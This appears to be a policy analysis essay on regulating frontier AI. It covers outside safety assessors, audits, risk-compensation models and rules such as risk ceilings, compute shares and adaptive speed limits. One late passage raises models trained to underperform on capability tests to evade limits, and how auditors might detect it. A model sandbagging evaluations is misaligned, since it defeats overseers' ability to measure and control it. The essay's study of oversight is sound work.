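In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors has access to the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She considers interviews important because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships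 over time.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but said it fell short of Altman's promise. That seems right to me. Assessors who can read training data and monitoring records for four months will learn much more than testers who see a finished model for a week. But when the company picks the interviewees, the errors most likely to go undetected are the ones it doesn't know about or doesn't want to discuss.

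Auditors also have limited time and expertise. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, two of them from METR, spent six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and acknowledged that the field lacks good ways to oversee many AI agents working together. Auditors who rely on AI to check AI therefore face some of the same measurement problem that audits are meant to solve.

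Confidentiality may be easier to deal with. Apollo Research has suggested that outside assessors examine a company's training runs in private and publish only their conclusions. These assessors could then spread the cost of specialist knowledge over several developers, if most developers agreed to take part. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. That is sensible for security flaws, because publishing them early would help attackers.

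### Safety cases and incident reports

A safety case helps by putting the burden of proof on the developer, since the reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the argument is convincing. It also makes the developer write down its assumptions, such as that the model did not recognise the test, so the reviewer can challenge them. Buhl and colleagues note the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also say that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of AI systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

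Incident reports provide evidence from real use, so they don't rely on a model behaving the same way in tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the reporting of serious incidents, and a California law sets requirements for it, but Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to judge their effect. They add that no standardised outside audits yet check whether companies follow their own safety policies.

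The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks Northfield's yearly risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 10%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 95% in the first case and 90% in the second, so after one such year the reviewer should raise the probability of the lower risk only from 50% to 51%. Learning about catastrophic risk this way would take decades, so a reporting scheme needs to collect near misses and small failures, which happen often enough to measure.

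### Evaluations that lower capability

In Trammell's model, safeguards and evaluations affect a developer differently, though people tend to call work on both AI safety. A safeguard raises S, while an evaluation changes only the developer's belief about S.

The overconfident lab with k = 0 has S = 2 but believes it has S = 4, so it chooses C = 4 and survival is 14%. If a new safeguard doubles both its true safety and its belief, the lab chooses C = 8 and survival stays at 14%. If an evaluation instead reveals the true value of S, the lab cuts C from 4 to 2 and survival rises to 37%, even though S has not changed.

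This evaluation is in the lab's own interest, because it raises the lab's expected payoff (the probability of survival multiplied by capability) from 0.54 to 0.74. Accordingly, when decision-makers underestimate risks, Trammell lists communicating those risks through evaluations as an alternative to safety work that may provoke risk compensation.

An accurate evaluation raises the chance of survival only if the lab had overestimated its safety. If the lab has S = 2 but believes it has 1, it chooses C = 1 and has a 61% chance of survival. After an accurate evaluation it goes faster, and its chance of survival falls to 37%. The lab is better off by its own values, but someone who cares mostly about avoiding a catastrophe would have preferred it to keep its mistaken belief.

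Under a permission system, a careful reviewer may hold a developer back for lack of good evidence. Suppose Northfield's true risk is 5%, but the tests are so crude that the reviewer can only be sure the risk is at most 10%. Under a 10% limit, Northfield can't scale at all. If better tests then show that the risk is at most 7%, Northfield may build a model that is 43% more dangerous, which raises its true risk to about 7.1%. That is within the limit and may be a good use of it. But the better tests have allowed Northfield to build a more capable model, as a safeguard would, without adding any protection.

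A developer that must demonstrate safety before it can scale has more reason to look for tests that will reassure the reviewer than for tests that might alarm them, similar to the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic. An evaluator with no stake in the result is more likely to look for evidence of danger.

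## Which allowance rules lower total risk

An allowance rule sets how much capability a developer may build, based on a reviewer's judgement of how safe the developer is. If the developer wants more capability than the rule allows, the rule determines how much of a safety gain remains as lower risk to the public. The rule's author can calculate that share before anyone does the safety work.

### Four rules for the same safety gain

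Suppose Northfield's risk follows Trammell's formula, so that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−C/S). It starts with C = 1 and S = 10, a risk of 9.5%, and new safeguards then double S to 20. What it may build next depends on the rule:

- Under a capability limit, C stays at 1.
- Under a shared-gain rule, capability may grow by half the percentage by which safety grew. Safety grew by 100%, so C may rise to 1.5.
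- Under a risk ceiling, the risk may not exceed the old 9.5%, so C may rise to 2.
- Under an allowance that rises with safety, the regulator rewards the improvement by raising the permitted C/S by half, from 0.1 to 0.15, so C may rise to 3.

| Rule | Capability, C | Risk | Offset share | Risk if S really reached only 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | 1 | 4.9% | 0% | 6.4% |
| Shared gain | 1.5 | 7.2% | 50% | 9.5% |
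| Risk ceiling | 2 | 9.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Rising allowance | 3 | 13.9% | 200% | 18.1% |

These offset shares compare values of C/S, which is the total hazard. Measured on the probability of a catastrophe, they would be 51% for the shared gain and 195% for the rising allowance. Measuring on C/S gives a simple formula. If safety grows by a factor g and the rule lets capability grow by a factor m, then C/S ends at m/g of its old value, when it would have fallen to 1/g at unchanged capability. So

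offset share = 1 − (1 − m/g) ÷ (1 − 1/g) = (m − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

The offset share is the percentage by which capability grows divided by the percentage by which safety grows. A regulator who wants the public to keep three-quarters of every safety gain can therefore let capability grow a quarter as fast as safety.

The formula gives the largest offset the rule permits, and a developer that doesn't use its whole allowance will have a smaller one. Trammell's developer with k = 1 would choose C = 9 at S = 10 and C = 19 at S = 20, so it would use its whole allowance under any of the four rules. If Northfield had no use for more than C = 1.2, the offset would be zero under the capability limit and 20% under the other three rules.

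The wording of a rule matters more when safety keeps improving. After three doublings, S is 80, and risk has fallen to 1.2% under the capability limit, stayed at 9.5% under the ceiling, and risen to 28.6% under the rising allowance if the regulator renews it each time. Under the shared-gain rule, risk depends on the level from which the regulator measures growth. If the regulator always uses the original level, C reaches 4.5 and the risk is 5.5%, and it can never go below 4.9% however safe Northfield becomes. If the regulator resets that level at each doubling, C reaches only about 3.4, the risk is 4.1%, and further doublings bring it closer to zero.

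### How much reward the safety work needs

The main argument for rewarding safety is that Northfield might not build the safeguards without the prospect of more capability. For the same work, it would get no extra capability under the capability limit, 0.5 units under the shared gain, 1 under the ceiling and 2 under the rising allowance.

Suppose Northfield will do the safety work only if it gains more than 0.7 units of capability. Under the ceiling, it does the work and ends at C = 2 and S = 20, with a risk of 9.5%. Under the shared-gain rule, the reward is too small, so it stays at C = 1 and S = 10, also with a risk of 9.5%. The public misses out on a more capable system, but a regulator who cares only about the risk from Northfield loses nothing by trying a shared gain instead of a ceiling.

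Choosing between the shared gain and the capability limit is harder. If Northfield does the work, the limit cuts the risk by 4.6 percentage points and the shared gain cuts it by 2.3. So the shared gain lowers the risk more on average only if it makes Northfield at least about twice as likely to do the work. If Northfield had a 30% chance of doing the work under the limit and an 80% chance under the shared gain, the expected cuts would be 1.4 and 1.8 points, respectively.

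A capability limit on its own also gives Northfield no reason to keep the safeguards it already has. If Northfield dropped half of them to save money and S fell to 5, the risk at C = 1 would rise to 18.1%, and Northfield would still be within the limit. A capability limit therefore also needs a minimum standard for safeguards. Under the rising allowance, the risk is instead lower if Northfield never does the safety work.

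### One budget for two developers

A regulator could instead set one budget for the whole industry and divide it between the developers. Suppose Northfield, with S = 10, has one competitor, Eastbrook, with S = 20. The budget is a combined C/S of 0.2, which means an 18.1% chance that at least one causes a catastrophe.

| Division of the budget | Northfield's C | Eastbrook's C | Combined C | Total risk |
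|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 1 | 2 | 3 | 18.1% |
| 0.05 to Northfield, 0.15 to Eastbrook | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 18.1% |
| 0.05 to Northfield, 0.125 to Eastbrook | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 16.1% |

Moving allowance to the safer developer, as in the second row, increases capability without changing total risk, because each unit of allowance supports twice as much capability at Eastbrook as at Northfield. Total risk falls only in the third row, where the regulator also cuts the budget from 0.2 to 0.175. Similarly, trading pollution permits makes a cap cheaper to meet, but only a lower cap reduces pollution.

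If Eastbrook becomes even safer and the budget stays the same, it builds more and the total risk remains 18.1%. To keep any of the gain, the regulator has to cancel some of the allowance each time a developer improves.

The combined figure counts two systems with C = 1 the same as one with C = 2. That may be reasonable for the number of people served, but not for a scientific problem that only the stronger system can solve. A budget does have an advantage over separate caps when new companies enter, because a newcomer has to get its allowance from another company's share. Under separate caps, every newcomer adds risk.

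### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes four ways for the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The project thinks the best option, if the government carried it out well, would be a separate cap on each company's risk. Its example is a rule that companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or of people permanently losing control of their future.

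The government would require a group of outside assessors with the same access as employees. Each assessor would estimate the risk a company would create over some future period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company. The estimates must cover future risk because nobody could correct the rule after an irreversible catastrophe.

A company at a cap of 1% risk per month has an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, because its chance of getting through twelve months without one is 0.99^12, or about 0.89. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within the year is 30% for three companies and 45% for five. If the same flaw would cause a catastrophe at all of them at once, the total would be closer to the 11% for a single company.

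The project acknowledges that its limit of roughly 1% risk a month for each of three companies is enormously high compared with the limit for aircraft. It derives the figure from the scenario behind Gan's model of a race, in which takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project guesses that its regime could cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which it says works out at the monthly figure.

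That arithmetic assumes 18 months, in which three companies at 1% a month reach a total of 42%. But the regime is supposed to slow them down, and the project thinks the United States could accept a delay of about a year. With that delay, three companies at 1% a month would reach 60% over 30 months. To keep the total at 40%, they would have to average about 0.6% a month. The project says risk would be lower in the early months, so the maximum for any one month would have to be higher than the average.

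By the project's figures, the cap would initially cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. After that, it would work like the risk ceiling in the table, and companies could use later safety gains to advance. The project wants this because it would give people more time with capable AI systems that could help with safety research.

The offset is 100% in any single month, but it may be smaller over the whole period. If better safeguards let a company finish in 20 months instead of 30, with the risk at 1% a month in both cases, its total risk falls from 26% to 18%. This assumes that the danger ends when the company finishes, which may not be true.

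A cap on risk can reward precautions that a simple slowdown would not. A company might choose an AI design that is safer but less efficient, spend more on monitoring, or give a named person the power to withdraw a model that misbehaves. The project also lists weaknesses. Companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe, and because the estimates are matters of judgement, nobody could prove that one was biased. A government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A cap on next month's risk may also do little to encourage research that takes years to produce results.

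### Meeting a ceiling before a deadline

A ceiling can also fail because safety research takes too long. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a limit on delay, since a foreign rival might catch up if the delay is too long.

Gan again uses the 18-month takeoff period. The hazard ceiling is about 0.05 a month for the industry, or 1.6% a month for each of three companies. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so the whole period can last at most 30 months.

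Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.8 a month just from operating, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times. In Gan's baseline, one halving takes 2.9 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety. Twenty times the usual computing power makes the research go only 2.7 times as fast. So the developer needs at least 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling.

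The minimum of 17.2 months fits within 30 months, but if safety research were half as productive, the minimum would be 34.4 months, and no schedule could satisfy both promises. Both could hold only if productivity were at least 57% of the baseline (17.2 ÷ 30). Even 57% is optimistic, because a developer that puts all its computing power into safety has none left to build the final model.

Gan then looks for a schedule that would work. The developer spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then does the 18 months of capability development that it would have done at full speed. Its computing power quadruples during the first year, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety.

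This schedule keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the baseline. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% when developers scale at full speed with baseline productivity. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any schedule keeps both promises.

Customers get no service for 30 months and, over five years, lose 13% of the value they would have received at full speed. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least at the baseline, a wait of 7.5 months would be enough. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value over five years, though about half of the value in the first two years. Nobody has yet measured how well safety research works, and better evidence about it would let the regulator keep the ceiling with much less loss to customers.

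A monthly ceiling on risk doesn't guarantee a low total. A developer that stayed at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Total risk is much lower under Gan's schedule because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period. As Gan points out, a regulator who wants to limit total risk would do better to set a risk budget for the whole period, though the developer would still have to do the necessary safety research in time.

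### Fixing the pace instead of the risk

Another of the AI Futures Project's options doesn't use risk estimates. It would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capability. Auditors couldn't easily tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish what they did with the 25%. A company that used that share to improve its models would pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use.

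Gan shows that under a rule like this, the productivity of safety research affects risk but not development dates. The offset share is therefore zero, as it is under a capability limit, but capability keeps rising on a fixed schedule. A risk ceiling instead limits the hazard and lets development dates move, so the delay is 12 months at Gan's baseline productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter.

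Fixing the shares by law also removes the need to decide how large a reward would get companies to do safety work. But the law can require only the spending, and a company could spend its 25% on research that protects nobody. The project suggests starting at about 5% and raising the share once the research proves useful.

Gan compares the rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 74-point reduction to a 24-point increase. A ceiling slows developers most near the end, when the models are already dangerous, and the delay helps only if the extra months produce enough protection. Minimum shares would also raise the risk, by 5.4 points, if safety research achieved nothing, because people would spend longer exposed to each dangerous model.

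The difference is larger when a foreign rival doesn't slow down. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and always races. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, the chances of a catastrophe anywhere in the world are:

| What the leading country does | Global risk |
|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Sets a monthly risk ceiling | 97% |
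| Makes developers do AI research with older models | 87% |
| Sets minimum shares for customers and safety, at their best level | 41% |

The ceiling lowers the risk from the leading country's own models, but it delays the finish until the follower has caught up with models that are equally powerful and less safe. The minimum shares spread the delay over the whole period. Their advantage shrinks if each country remains a danger until it finishes. In that case the global risk is 86% with the minimum shares and 99% with either a race or a ceiling.

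### Speed limits that follow the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a regulator who may not know in advance how dangerous a technology is, and may know less about it than the company does. In the model, people learn about the technology by scaling it up, which may reveal a danger too late to reverse it, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company is more eager to go ahead than the public would be, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

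They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out what it would do if it ran the company itself with only the evidence it has.

The company may have better evidence than the regulator. If that evidence is reassuring, the company goes up to the speed limit, and the public gets what the regulator planned. If it is alarming enough that even a risk-tolerant company wants to go slower, the more cautious public also benefits from going slower. The result is therefore never worse than the regulator's own plan, whatever the company knows, and no other rule can guarantee more. The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to apply later, so it doesn't require the regulator to commit in advance.

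Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that a regulator shouldn't offer a company better financial terms the closer it gets to the limit, because such terms discourage a company from stopping early when it has private reasons to worry. The best rule can still give permission to scale, as long as it doesn't include a bonus for using all of that permission.

A speed limit of this kind doesn't necessarily lower total risk, because the regulator raises it after good news about safety and weighs the benefits as well as the harms. In Trammell's model, a regulator with k = 10 would allow no capability at S = 10 and would allow C = 10 at S = 20. The risk would rise from zero to 39%, but the regulator would prefer this because its expected payoff would rise from 10 to about 12.

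Even so, limiting how fast a developer can scale keeps risk lower for a time. Under the risk ceiling, Northfield could go from C = 1 to C = 2 as soon as its safeguards were ready. If it could raise C by only 0.25 a year, its risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.5% over four years, and the offset share would average 50% over those years instead of 100%. If its safety kept improving, the risk might never get back to 9.5%.

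The model has one company and no rivals, and the company does no safety work of its own. The model can include protections that other people develop while the company waits, but it can't show whether a speed limit would encourage the company to develop its own. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Delay and measurement

The rules also differ in how much benefit they delay and in what a regulator would have to know:

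| Rule | What the developer gains from more safety | What the public has to wait for | What the regulator must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | No extra capability | All further capability, until the regulator raises the limit | Capability, and whether safeguards are still in place |
| Shared gain | Some of the capability that the safeguards could support | The rest of that capability | Capability, and safety before and after |
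| Risk ceiling | All the capability that the safeguards can support | Systems too dangerous for the present safeguards | The risk itself |
| Rising allowance | More capability than the safeguards can support | Very little | The risk itself |
| Minimum shares of computing power | No extra capability | Stronger models | How companies use their chips, and what they publish |
| Adaptive speed limit | A higher limit later, if the evidence is good | Anything above the present limit | Capability, and the evidence about danger |

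The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warns that slowing frontier AI development could delay economic growth and new medicines. It proposes thresholds for the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research. The government would encourage companies that crossed one to move chips and staff into safety research or wider use of existing AI. In Gan's comparison of the rules, the minimum shares raise the portion of computing power that serves customers from 45% to about 67%, so customers would get more service from weaker models. That reduces the losses from delay, although wider use can add its own risk.

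Capability is easier to measure than risk, because a regulator can run a standard set of tests. The AI Futures Project suggests combining an existing index with private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might still train its models to do badly on these tests to stay under a limit. The project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks.

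A risk ceiling requires a number that no test provides directly. The last column of the four-rule table shows the effect of an error in the safety estimate. If S had reached only 15 instead of 20, the true risk would be 12.5% under the ceiling, which is higher than before the safety work, and 9.5% under the shared gain. A shared-gain rule therefore leaves some room for error, while a ceiling set at the old level leaves none.

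### Choosing safety work that is hard to offset

Researchers and funders usually can't choose the allowance rule, but they can choose which safety work to do. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends favouring work that mainly protects systems already due for release, and that advice holds even under a risk ceiling.

If Northfield, again at C = 1 and S = 10, adds a safeguard that doubles safety only for models up to C = 1, the risk of its present model falls from 9.5% to 4.9%. A more capable model would have no more protection than before, so it would exceed the ceiling and Northfield couldn't build it. The public keeps the whole gain, whereas the same ceiling gave a 100% offset when the safeguard also protected stronger models. Safeguards of this kind might include closing a security hole in a product already on sale or blocking a kind of misuse that depends on one model's particular weaknesses.

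The value k also matters when no rule restrains the developer. Trammell suggests that if people in the United States value life without advanced AI more than people in China do, because they are richer, general safety work on American systems would produce more risk compensation than the same work on Chinese ones. If people in China valued it more, he would expect the opposite. If a limit stops the developer from going as far as it otherwise would, k makes no difference, because the developer goes up to the limit whatever k is. For this reason, Trammell also suggests pushing for policies that cap capability.

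There are also good reasons to work on the safety of stronger models. Trammell notes that if many people are already working on the models close to release, extra work on them may only replace what others would have done. The 12-month schedule in Gan's paper depends on early safety research continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, the developer couldn't meet the ceiling on that schedule even at the baseline productivity. Safety research that carries over to stronger models is therefore the most likely to lead to compensation, but a developer needs it to meet a strict ceiling in time.

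The best safety research to fund depends on the rule. If a government fixes capability or the pace of development, funders can support research that protects future models without giving developers a reason to build them sooner. If there is no rule, or only a ceiling at the present level of risk, research keeps more of its benefit when it protects models already in use.
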